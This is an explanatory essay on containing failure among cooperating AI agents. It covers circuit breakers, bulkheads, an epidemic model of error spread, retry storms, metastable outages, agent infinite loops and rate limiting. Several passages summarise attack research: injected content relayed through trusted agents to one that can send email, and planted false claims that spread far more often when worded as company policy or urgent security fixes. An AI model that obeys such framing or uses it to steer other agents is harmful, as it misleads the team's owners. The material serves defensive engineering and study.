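# Circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks for containing the spread of failure among AI agents

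## How failure spreads among AI agents and what containment means

Circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks are devices that keep a failure in one part of a system from spreading to other parts. The names come from electrical wiring, shipbuilding and land management. Software engineers adopted the circuit breaker and the bulkhead for large online services, where one slow component can bring down many others. Developers now face a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs that use language models and pass work and messages to one another. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in connected parts. Containment means keeping a cascade small. A common measure of success is the blast radius, the share of the system or its work that one fault affects.

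### Agents, links and a team of four

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out (for example, by querying a database or sending an email), and the result becomes part of the model's next input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding and includes tools, memory and communication protocols in it. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or work products to do a shared task. A link is a channel through which one agent's output enters another's input.

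Links between agents that never message each other are easy to overlook. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-agent systems to include agents that interact only by modifying a shared environment, so a common folder is a link as soon as one agent writes to it and another reads from it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", is a survey of 197 works that counts participants as separate agents if others can address them separately. Two such participants count as two agents even if they run on the same underlying model, while a program that drafts, criticises and revises its own answer counts as one. This boundary suits the study of containment because a device that stops traffic needs a sender on one side and a receiver on the other.

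Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary manufacturer whose supply chain runs on four agents. A forecasting agent predicts demand, a procurement agent orders raw materials, a planning agent schedules the factory and a logistics agent arranges shipping. The forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The procurement agent works out the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at a premium, and the planning agent also receives the inflated forecast. Nothing crashes, and every message has the expected format. This is a silent failure, meaning that the output is wrong but well formed, so ordinary health checks pass.

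The same supply team could be linked in several patterns. In a chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. In a star, one agent (the hub) hands out the work and collects the results, and the others (the leaves) communicate only with the hub. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's output. How far the misreading of the chart spreads depends a good deal on the pattern the manufacturer chose.

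### Load, errors and hostile instructions

Three quite different things can spread along the links, and a device that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

Load spreads when a slow or dead agent holds up the agents that call it. If the logistics agent begins to take ten minutes over each answer, the planning agent waits, its queue grows, and whatever calls the planning agent starts to wait as well. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014), a short article on software design, describes the same problem in ordinary services, where many callers waiting on one unresponsive supplier can run out of critical resources and the failure cascades across several systems. Callers that retry failed requests can make the overload self-sustaining. This load travels backwards, from the agent that receives a call to the agents that made it, and shows clearly in timeouts and queue lengths.

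Plausible errors spread forwards. The false forecast of 105,000 units passes from the agent that produced it to the agents that use it, without triggering a timeout. Reid and colleagues argue that agents are especially prone to this because an agent typically accepts a flawed input as a valid premise, where a human colleague might question it. They also point out that agents' abilities are uneven in ways people do not expect, so an agent that analyses market trends very well may still be unable to read a graph reliably. A good record on hard tasks is therefore weak evidence that the next simple output is right.

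Hostile instructions are text that causes an agent to do something its owner did not ask for. They can come from an outside web page or document, or from a compromised agent on the team, meaning one that an attacker controls. Yang and colleagues trace one attack in which outside content passes through several trusted agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each step looks acceptable to the agent that takes it, and the violation shows only when someone follows the whole path. Hostile text spreads forwards, as errors do, but an attacker chooses its wording and point of entry and can revise both after a failed attempt.

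The categories can overlap. Yang and colleagues list "containment failure", where an attacker's influence escapes the agent it entered, separately from loss of availability, where one agent's trouble degrades the service that others receive. They then cite an attack called CORBA that causes both by spreading a tendency to block from agent to agent. They find plenty of research on propagation, but CORBA is the only direct evidence they list for attacks on shared resources. Much of what anyone can say about load among agents therefore rests on experience with older software.

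### The devices

A circuit breaker stops traffic over a connection when a fault signal passes a threshold, and can later restore it. Fowler credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the software version. After a set number of failures, this version immediately returns an error for every further call. After an interval, it lets a trial call through and resumes traffic if that call succeeds.

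A bulkhead is a standing division of resources, permissions or channels that keeps a fault within one compartment. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern*, a guide for designers of cloud software, traces the name to the partitions in a ship's hull, which confine water to the damaged section.

A firebreak is a set of links that someone has removed, or keeps closed, so that a fault cannot spread from one group of agents to another. The idea comes from the strip of cleared ground that *Firebreak*, a Rangelands Gateway glossary entry for land managers, defines as a barrier that exists before a fire starts.

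"Circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated technique for a single model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model so that its internal processing breaks off when it starts to produce harmful output.

A circuit breaker acts on a signal, so one that counts timeouts will stay closed while the false forecast passes through it. Bulkheads and firebreaks don't depend on detection, so their drawbacks are present even when nothing has failed.

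### A model of how an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted the mathematics of contagion on networks to teams of agents. Their model follows a single false claim, which may contradict the facts of the task or, as with the misread chart, the evidence the agent had. An agent has adopted the claim when its output asserts it or when its conclusion would not hold without it. By this definition, the procurement agent has adopted the false forecast as soon as it orders materials for 105,000 units, whether or not it repeats the number.

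Time runs in rounds. For each agent i, the model keeps an adoption probability sᵢ(t), the chance that the agent holds the claim in round t. The average of these probabilities over all agents is the coverage, S(t). Two rates govern how the probabilities change:

- The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an agent holding the error passes it on over one link in one round.
- The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the error in one round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

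Take an agent that does not yet hold the claim. Each agent j that it reads holds the claim with probability sⱼ(t) and passes it on with probability β, so the chance that j fails to infect it is 1 − β·sⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms, and the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus that product. An agent that already holds the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. Together these give the update rule:

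sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents that agent i reads. Early on, when every probability is small, the rule simplifies. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to one, and the bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. What remains is linear, and its growth depends on one property of the network, the spectral radius, ρ. To find ρ, write the links as a table with a row and a column for each agent, and enter a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of that table, and it measures how strongly the network feeds a signal back into itself. Each round then multiplies the error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ. That factor exceeds one, and the error grows, when

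βρ > δ.

In a mesh of six agents, every agent reads five others, so ρ is 5. For meshes, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, which gives a growth factor of (1 − 0.025) + 5 × 0.37, or about 2.8. The full rule gives the same result for the first round if exactly one agent starts with the error. That agent keeps the error with probability 0.975 and each of the other five picks it up with probability 0.37, so the expected number of holders rises from one to about 2.8. Growth then slows because fewer agents remain without the error. The full rule gives about 4.8 holders after two rounds and 5.7 after three, whereas unchecked 2.8-fold growth would exceed the team's six members by the second round.

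These figures are extrapolated from values fitted to teams of five agents, for which ρ is 4, and nobody has shown that β stays the same in larger teams.

### Where the growth condition misleads

A one-way chain shows the limits of the condition. In a chain, no output returns to an agent that helped produce it, so there is no feedback and ρ is exactly zero. The left side of the inequality is then zero for any β, and the condition predicts no growth. But Xie and colleagues measured 92% final coverage in their chain. The following table lists their fitted rates and measured coverage alongside the ρ and growth factor calculated from each layout.

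| Layout (five agents) | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Growth factor, 1 − δ + βρ | Measured final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, two-way links | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92.0% |

This is because the condition describes growth by feedback, whereas an error can pass down a line without feedback by crossing each link once. With β at 0.92, a false forecast at the head of the four-agent supply chain has about a 78% chance (0.92³) of reaching the logistics agent on a single pass. The error must eventually fade, as the condition implies, because nothing renews it. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent would need nearly 140 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the claim, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

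Xie and colleagues also tested a chain with a few backward links added at random. A single backward link between neighbours creates a loop and raises ρ from zero to at least one, so under the condition this layout should be more dangerous than the plain chain. Yet its final coverage was lower, at 82.3%. Over a handful of rounds, then, ρ is a poor guide to how many agents an error will reach. It is a better guide to whether the error can persist while the agents keep communicating.

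The rates also warrant caution. To get a clean signal, Xie and colleagues fitted them to the spread of a random, meaningless codeword, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact string. This is a sensible way to test whether the curves fit, but an agent has no grounds for rejecting a meaningless codeword, so the tiny values of δ may be a poor guide to how often agents correct real mistakes. The fits to logs of actual attacks gave similarly low recovery rates (0.02 at most), but they were much looser, with a mean squared error of 0.029, which means they typically missed coverage by about 17 percentage points.

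The fitted β also varied with how the agents were connected. The same kind of codeword gave 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 in a mesh. One message may count for less when it arrives with three others. Part of the gap may also come from the fitting procedure, which gives every agent the same starting probability regardless of where the codeword entered. Whatever the cause, an engineer who removes links from a mesh should not assume that the remaining links will keep transmitting at the same rate.

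The assumption of independent attempts is also doubtful, since agents that run on the same model or repeat the same source will tend to fail together. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ/δ as a heuristic for early analysis and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk. That seems about right, since the model is much more useful for separating the causes of spread than for forecasting what will happen to a particular team.

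### Measurements on six frameworks

The more direct evidence comes from experiments by Xie and colleagues with six frameworks, the software toolkits developers use to assemble agents into teams. In each framework, they planted an error by writing a plausible but outdated notice about a data source migration into one agent's standing instructions. They then counted the agents whose output passed on the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

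The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks: MetaGPT (arranged as a chain), LangGraph and CrewAI (stars), and AutoGen and CAMEL (meshes). In the sixth, LangChain, which is also a chain, average infection was 89.2% and varied widely between runs. The error advanced one step at a time in the chains, spread suddenly in the stars once the hub had adopted it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three message steps. Several of the teams had an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

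These results are less dramatic than they sound. The teams had three or four members, so "every agent" means that only two or three agents adopted the error after the first. The error was also in an agent's standing instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative, so the first adoption was probably close to certain. Most importantly, the errors were planted, so the experiments measure what happens once an error is in place, not how often agents produce such errors by themselves.

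In the two star frameworks, an error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at a leaf infected an average of 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues conclude that the hub acts as a barrier between the leaves, which fits the layout, since a leaf's output can reach another leaf only through the hub. But a single agent in a team of four is already 25%, so an average of 9.7% implies that in many runs not even the seeded leaf carried the error forward. One possible reason is that LangGraph's hub activates only the workers it selects, and a worker that never runs produces no output to count. Infection from the leaves may therefore be low partly because some errors never started, and not only because the hub stopped them.

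The wording of a false claim also affects whether it spreads. In a second set of experiments, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim through an ordinary message and checked whether the team's final product contained it. The bare claim's success rate was near zero in most settings and peaked at 46.7%, in MetaGPT on mathematical problems. When they presented the claim as a matter of compliance, with phrases such as "per company policy", it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was roughly 32% to 52%. Claims presented as urgent security fixes succeeded about as often. An attacker can therefore raise β by rephrasing a claim, without changing the links between agents. A transmission rate measured on accidental errors may thus be far too low for a team with a compromised member.

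### What a containment device can change

A containment device can act on any term of the inequality βρ > δ, by lowering transmission (β), removing links (ρ), or speeding up recovery (δ).

Lowering transmission means making each message less likely to infect its reader. One way is to remove unsupported claims before delivery, which is the main idea behind the defence that Xie and colleagues built. In the six-agent mesh, with δ at 0.025 and ρ at 5, β would have to fall from 0.37 to below 0.005 to stop the early growth. A smaller reduction would still slow the spread, which may be enough if the task ends after a few rounds or a person looks at the output.

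Circuit breakers remove links for as long as they stay open, while firebreaks and bulkheads that close channels permanently remove them for good. To stop errors from growing at the fitted mesh rates, removing links would have to bring ρ below about 0.07. Any layout with a loop has a ρ of at least one, so only a team with no loops would meet this condition. Such a team is a chain or something like it, and an error can still travel down it. A more modest aim is to cut the links between groups, which caps the number of agents that one error can reach, however freely it circulates on its own side of the cut.

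Speeding up recovery means getting agents to drop the error sooner, by correcting them, restarting them or restoring an earlier state. This alone would not stop the spread in the six-agent mesh. Even if every agent discarded the error after a single round (δ = 1), the growth factor would be 1.85, so the agents would reinfect one another faster than they recovered. Stored data can also reinfect agents. Yang and colleagues note that memories, files and delegated permissions may let an attack persist after its source is gone, and that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. If the manufacturer restarts its procurement agent but leaves the forecast of 105,000 units in a shared folder, the restarted agent will read the same number and probably place the same order.

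## Retry storms and other loops that amplify failure

The restarted procurement agent goes wrong because it tries again with the same input. Retrying is still the standard response to failure in software, and it usually works because problems such as a dropped message or a server restart are often gone a second later. Most programs that call another service therefore retry a failed call a few times before giving up. But when a call fails because the service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load, and every other caller is probably retrying at about the same time. Engineers call the result a retry storm.

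### How retries multiply

Suppose a request passes through a coordinating agent, a planning agent and the program that runs the planning agent's tool calls before it reaches a database, and each of these three layers makes up to four attempts. If the database is down, the lowest layer calls it four times and reports a failure. The layer above counts that as one failed attempt and tries again, which produces four more calls. By the time the top layer stops retrying, the database has received 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. In general, n attempts at each of k layers can turn one request into nᵏ calls. Four attempts is reasonable for any one layer, and the person who chose that number may not know how often the other layers retry.

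The worst case happens only if every call fails. If each call to the database fails with probability p, independently of the others, the three layers together behave like one caller that makes up to 64 attempts and stops at the first success. The expected number of calls per request is (1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p), which gives the following values.

| Share of calls that fail | Expected calls per request |
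|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

On an ordinary day, the retries add almost no load, so a team could run this system for years without noticing how far it can multiply its own traffic. It is also optimistic to assume that calls fail independently, since calls to an overloaded service tend to fail together.

A similar calculation shows when overload can sustain itself. Let callers send L new requests a second to a service that can complete C a second, and let them try each request up to n times. If every attempt fails, the service receives nL calls a second. Retries alone can therefore keep it overloaded once nL exceeds C, or

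L > C/n.

With four attempts per request, the service is at risk when its load before retries exceeds a quarter of its capacity. That threshold falls to 1.6% with 64 attempts, as in the three-layer example.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, gave a general account of collapses that sustain themselves after their trigger is gone, which they called metastable failures. One of their examples is a web application that is safe below 150 queries a second. This limit follows from the condition above, because the database can answer about 300 queries a second and the application retries each failed query once, so C/n is 300/2.

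Suppose the application is sending the database 280 queries a second when a trigger occurs: the network connection between them drops for a few seconds. When the connection returns, the database receives 280 new queries a second and up to 280 repeats, far more than it can answer. Queries wait in the queue until the application stops waiting and sends them again. The database still processes the abandoned queries because it cannot detect that the application has stopped waiting for them, so it works at full capacity while producing almost nothing of use.

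Repairing the network doesn't help at this stage, because the retries keep the database overloaded. Someone has to stop the retries or hold the load below 150 queries a second until the backlog clears. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) gives metastability as one important reason that turning a system off and on again works so well.

Bronson and colleagues distinguish a stable state, in which a system recovers from a temporary overload by itself, from a vulnerable state, in which it handles its normal load but a large enough trigger can make it fail. In their example, the application is stable below 150 queries a second and vulnerable between 150 and 300. Operators run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is much cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a database that can handle 300 requests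 a second. If the operator adds a cache (a store of recent answers) that answers 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 requests a second, but all 3,000 can reach the database if the cache fails.

### Evidence from large outages

Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to see how common metastable failures were. They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. At Amazon Web Services, these failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages of the preceding decade. Retries were the most common sustaining mechanism and appeared in more than half of the public incidents. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs made up about 45% of the triggers, and around 35% of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load.

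These outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for instance by refusing requests. Huang and colleagues had to judge from reports of uneven quality whether a failure had sustained itself, and they mark several of the 21 as only plausible. Their sample also contains only incidents that someone thought worth reporting publicly, so the percentages describe serious outages. Metastable failures presumably make up a much smaller share of all software failures.

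The Twitter case shows that a failure can persist without retries. Garbage collection, the routine a program uses to reclaim memory it no longer needs, kept that failure going. Such background work can reduce a system's capacity and keep it low after the trigger has passed. Huang and colleagues therefore extended the original account to cover loops that reduce capacity as well as loops that add load.

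AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes a more recent example, the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. Just before midnight, a fault in the automated management of network addresses made the DynamoDB database unreachable. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including the system that manages the physical servers of EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service. That system holds a lease on each server and renews it through a check every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed for more than two and a half hours and leases expired.

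Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 AM, which removed the trigger. By then so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM, after trying other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM. The sequence closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS does not use the word "metastable". The repeated work came from the recovery process itself, so limiting customers' retries would not have broken this loop.

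### Where the tipping point lies

A system that meets the condition L > C/n can collapse in this way, but not every such system will. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which ones will before a failure occurs. Their test case is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 5. Its clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times, so n is 6 and the server is at risk above 1.7 requests a second, well below the load it receives.

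The simulation ran for five minutes at a normal load of 5 requests a second, ten minutes at 15, and thirty minutes back at 5. The server never recovered when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35. The reason is probably the waiting time. A full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear, and clients give up long before then. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request that enters it gets an answer in time. The server then completes 10 useful requests a second while only 5 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks.

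Isaacs and colleagues used a mathematical model that runs in seconds to locate the tipping point at a queue of about 40 requests with at least 30 more waiting to retry. They then checked the model's predictions in a detailed simulation and on real cloud infrastructure with a dummy service. The match was good, but retries made up a 20% larger share of requests on the real infrastructure than in the simulation. They have so far simulated chains of up to three dependent services.

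Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom, and that the underlying fault is a cycle of components that would each settle down alone but disturb one another when connected. A client retries to get its own requests completed, and a server clears its backlog by working through its queue in order. Each behavior is sensible, but together the retries fill the queue and the full queue causes more retries.

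Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that handling new requests before retries can eliminate a retry storm without making clients wait longer between attempts, which is the usual approach. In their model, a server can process 35 requests in each time step and receives 30 new ones. After a large enough surge, it spends much of its time answering retries of requests it has already served. If it handles new requests first, all 30 always fit, and the remaining capacity of 5 goes to the backlog. The server must be able to tell a retry from a new request.

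They also describe a metastable failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers continually rose and fell. Something similar happened later in the AWS outage. New virtual machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks on the system that distributes traffic alternately failed and passed, repeatedly taking equipment out of service and returning it. The constant changes overloaded the health checks. This triggered automatic transfers of traffic, which are meant to contain failures but here removed still more working equipment. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic transfers at 9:36 AM.

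### Infinite loops in agent programs

Isaacs and colleagues list an OpenAI outage among widely reported recent examples of metastable failure, so the services that provide agents' models can fail this way too. Agents also introduce loops of their own, because in the simplest designs an agent keeps running until the model indicates that the task is done.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective condition for stopping. Two common arrangements do not count as effective. The first is an exit that depends on the model's output, because the model may never produce that output. The second is a limit in the wrong place. For example, a cap on the number of turns in each run of an agent does not stop an evaluator from repeatedly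 sending work back and starting new runs.

Hou and colleagues built a scanner that reads a program's source code without running it. It maps the paths by which outputs return as inputs, checks whether a path can keep reaching an expensive step, and looks for a limit that covers the whole path. They applied it to 6,549 Python agent projects built with eight popular frameworks. The scanner found 340 candidates, a language model reduced these to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects.

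Unbounded retries accounted for 17 of the 68, unbounded tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no limit on turns for 14. One project, LiteRAG, repeatedly asks a model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept, so a model that kept producing badly formatted plans would keep it running indefinitely. When a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty or malformed reply, it adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

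The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, which is somewhat reassuring. But the scanner probably missed some cases, since a review of alerts from two other methods found seven more. The count also excludes loops covered by the frameworks' own limits, some of which are on by default, even if a loop would waste a lot of work before reaching its limit. On the other hand, the confirmed cases are places where a program could loop forever, and Hou and colleagues do not report how often any of them did.

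The bigger gap is that Hou and colleagues exclude loops in which agents make no progress only because of what they say to each other, which reading code cannot reveal. Suppose the planning agent asks the procurement agent to confirm an order for 105,000 units. The procurement agent replies that the quantity looks unusual and asks the planning agent to confirm the forecast, but the planning agent just repeats its request. Both agents are behaving responsibly, each message differs a little from the last, and the code may be identical to that of a team that finishes in four turns. If the program allows 50 turns, the scanner would correctly classify the conversation as bounded, but the agents could still use all 50 repeating this exchange.

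### Failed attempts that stay in the context

The calculations so far treat each retry as a fresh attempt. When a conventional program retries a database query, the earlier failure doesn't affect what it sends. Agents are different because the surrounding software normally records the failed call and its error message in the agent's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Developers do this so the model can learn from the error.

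Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this works in six small language models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The main experiments used a simulated office with twelve tools, for tasks such as finding a contact or creating a calendar event. Gumaan took a point at which the model had to make a call, wrote a faulty version of the correct call, and measured how likely the model was to produce that faulty call before and after the record of its failure entered the context. The measure, which Gumaan calls the corrective gain, is

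G = log P(failed call | context before) − log P(failed call | context after).

G is positive if the record helps by making the failed call less likely, but it was negative for all six models. It averaged about −1.03 per token (a word or piece of a word), which means the record multiplied the odds of each token of the failed call by about 2.8. When Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, the record raised the failed call's share of the probability from 0.06 to 0.54.

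Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the context. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, 83% of the increase remained. The models were largely copying text they had just seen, and the error message did little to prevent this. In the two models that Gumaan tested with repeated failures, a second identical failure multiplied the probability of the whole call by a further factor of about 28, and a third roughly doubled it again.

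These experiments exaggerate the effect in one respect. Gumaan wrote the faulty calls, and none of the models would have made them unprompted, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. The probability of an agent's own mistake has less room to rise because the agent was already fairly likely to make it. The results also varied widely between models. When each model always chose its most likely next token, the smallest repeated the failed call exactly in 43% of cases, while two of the six never did.

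Gumaan therefore also let one model with about 500 million parameters work freely on 24 tasks and make its own mistakes. The table compares five ways of handling a failed call.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
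| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep both but block the exact wording from being produced again | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt, which is roughly what restarting an agent from a clean state does, gave the worst result. The model always chose its most likely next token, so when it received an identical context it made the same call again. Gumaan notes that some randomness in the choice of tokens would weaken this effect. To contain the failure, a restart needs to change something the agent reads, as the manufacturer found with the forecast in its shared folder.

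The treatments that reduced repetition most did not help the model solve more tasks. Blocking repeats stopped the model from wasting attempts, but a model this small often had nothing better to try. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of tasks solved, though Gumaan does not claim to know why, and the fall in repetition could have been due to chance. With only 24 tasks, differences of a few percentage points in the table mean very little.

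It is unclear how much of this applies to the far larger models that companies use in most serious agents. In each model family Gumaan tested, the effect was weaker in the larger model. Extending this trend suggests that the effect would vanish at around 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Gumaan also cites earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where treating an agent's retries as independent overestimated its success rate over three attempts by 17.4 percentage points. This suggests that earlier failures can hinder later attempts on realistic tasks too, although not necessarily through copying. If so, the table of expected calls at the start of this section is too optimistic for agents, because p rises with each attempt.

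### Longer prompts and additional agents

An agent's retries also become more expensive as they go on. Each turn adds text to the context, and the model reads the whole context again on the next turn. If the context starts at P tokens and grows by a tokens a turn, the total that the model reads over m turns is

mP + a·m(m − 1)/2.

A stuck agent demands more work from the model service with every turn, even if it makes no more calls per minute, because the model has to read a longer context each time. If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 500 each turn, the model reads 42,500 tokens over ten turns and about 2.7 million over a hundred. That is 63 times as many tokens for ten times the turns. Providers can reduce this work by storing the part of the context that has not changed, but it still grows with each turn.

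Context growth can eventually stop a loop, because every model has a maximum context length. Hou and colleagues judged that 19 of their 68 loops could reach that maximum. But an agent that reaches it returns an error, and a coordinating agent that treats the error as an ordinary failure may assign the task again.

Retries can repeat actions as well as computation. Suppose the procurement agent places an order and tries again because the confirmation is late. A conventional program can attach an identifier to the order so that the supplier ignores a second copy. An agent that reconsiders the problem may write a slightly different order, with another quantity or another supplier, and a check for duplicates would let it through. The manufacturer then has two shipments on the way, and stopping the loop will not cancel either.

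Finally, some agents can start other agents. In the formula nᵏ, the number of layers k is normally set by the system's design, so an engineer can work out the worst case in advance. But an agent that delegates when it gets stuck adds layers while the system is running. If every stuck agent starts three helpers, and the helpers get stuck for the same reason, four rounds of delegation produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 additional agents. A cap on each agent's own attempts would not prevent this growth, because every new agent begins with a full allowance. There is still little evidence that this growth happens in practice. Only 5 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed fell into the category that includes delegation, and the scan could not measure how many agents any of them would have started.

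## Rate limits, retry budgets and load shedding

Retry storms, infinite loops and runaway delegation all do damage by generating too many calls, tokens or new agents. Flow controls limit that volume, and they work even if nobody knows why it is rising. The most familiar is the rate limit, a cap on how many calls, messages, tokens or actions a system allows in a given period.

### Token buckets

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket starts with b permits and gains r more each minute, but never holds more than b. (Engineers call the permits "tokens", but they are unrelated to the text tokens that a model reads.) Each call uses one permit, and if the bucket is empty, the call must wait or fail. Over t minutes, the service therefore accepts at most b + rt calls.

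Suppose the manufacturer's procurement agent gets stuck and calls a price service once a second. The service allows a burst of 20 calls and refills that allowance at 10 calls a minute. The agent uses 60 calls a minute and regains 10, so a full allowance lasts 24 seconds, after which the agent can make only 10 calls a minute. It makes at most 620 calls in the first hour instead of 3,600. But the agent could still make nearly 29,000 calls over a weekend, so stopping it also requires a cap on the total number of calls.

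*Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) notes that a provider must also decide how much service each request uses and whose allowance it comes out of, such as that of a user or an API key (a code that identifies the calling software). Both choices are awkward for agents. If ten agents share a key, one stuck agent can use up the allowance of the other nine, but giving each agent its own key makes the team's limit ten times higher. Counting each call as one permit ignores the growth of a stuck agent's context, which in the earlier example makes the hundredth call about 26 times as long as the first.

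*Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, calls queries per second a poor measure of a service's load, because queries need different amounts of computing and those amounts change over time. Google's engineers usually measure processor time instead. For agents, the nearest equivalent is probably the number of tokens the model processes.

In one of the chapter's examples, four customers have limits that add up to 13,000 units of processor time on a service that has only 10,000. This works because customers rarely reach their limits at the same time, but agents that run on the same model and respond to the same event may well do so.

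### Backoff and jitter

A rate limit protects the service, but clients still have to decide when to try again. With exponential backoff, a client doubles its wait after each failure, for instance from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8, up to some maximum. But if 100 agents fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule, they will all retry at the same moment too. AWS's developer guidance, *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), therefore recommends adding jitter, a random variation in each wait. If each agent picks a random wait of up to 8 seconds, the 100 retries arrive at an average of 12.5 a second. According to Brooker's 2023 update to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, most of AWS's software libraries now support backoff and jitter.

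*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested whether conversations survive when a gateway switches between model providers. When the main provider failed, 100 conversations moved at once to a fallback that accepted only 15 requests a minute. Without jitter, the rejected requests all waited exactly two seconds and tried again together, which works out at up to 3,000 requests a minute. The fallback never became usable, and the gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

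Pandey and Singh then changed the wait to

min(30, 2ᵃ + u) seconds,

where a is the number of the attempt, counting from zero, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. They report that the crashes stopped, and they conclude that backoff with jitter is necessary and sufficient to prevent this kind of storm.

That conclusion is too strong. They saw the storm during development and did not run a controlled comparison, and the 750 switches in their main results went to a different fallback provider. They also work for a company that runs such a gateway. In any case, backoff could not have made the original arrangement work. At 15 requests a minute, the fallback would need more than six minutes to serve 100 requests, but the waits across up to five retries total no more than 36 seconds, so most of the requests would have run out of attempts.

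More generally, backoff delays retries without reducing their number. With n attempts per request, overload can still sustain itself once new requests exceed 1/n of capacity, whether the attempts are a second or a minute apart. Backoff works well if the overload ends before the delayed retries arrive, or if a waiting client sends no new work. An agent that pauses until its call succeeds sends no new work, but when agents start each time a customer sends an email, new requests keep arriving while earlier ones wait.

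### Retry budgets and client-side throttling

A retry budget reduces the number of retries. The O'Reilly chapter describes clients at Google that try each request at most three times and stop retrying when retries reach 10% of their requests. If only a few calls fail, clients can retry them all within the budget. In an outage, three attempts per request would nearly triple the load, but the budget limits it to about 1.1 times the original.

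Three layers with such budgets multiply the load by at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, compared with 64 for three layers that each make four attempts. Overload can then sustain itself only when the load before retries exceeds 75% of capacity, instead of 1.6%. However, most failed requests in an outage get no second attempt, even when a retry would have succeeded.

A retry budget set as a percentage of calls works only with a fair amount of traffic. Under a strict 10% budget, an agent that makes five calls an hour could never retry. It therefore makes sense to apply the budget in the software through which the whole team makes its calls.

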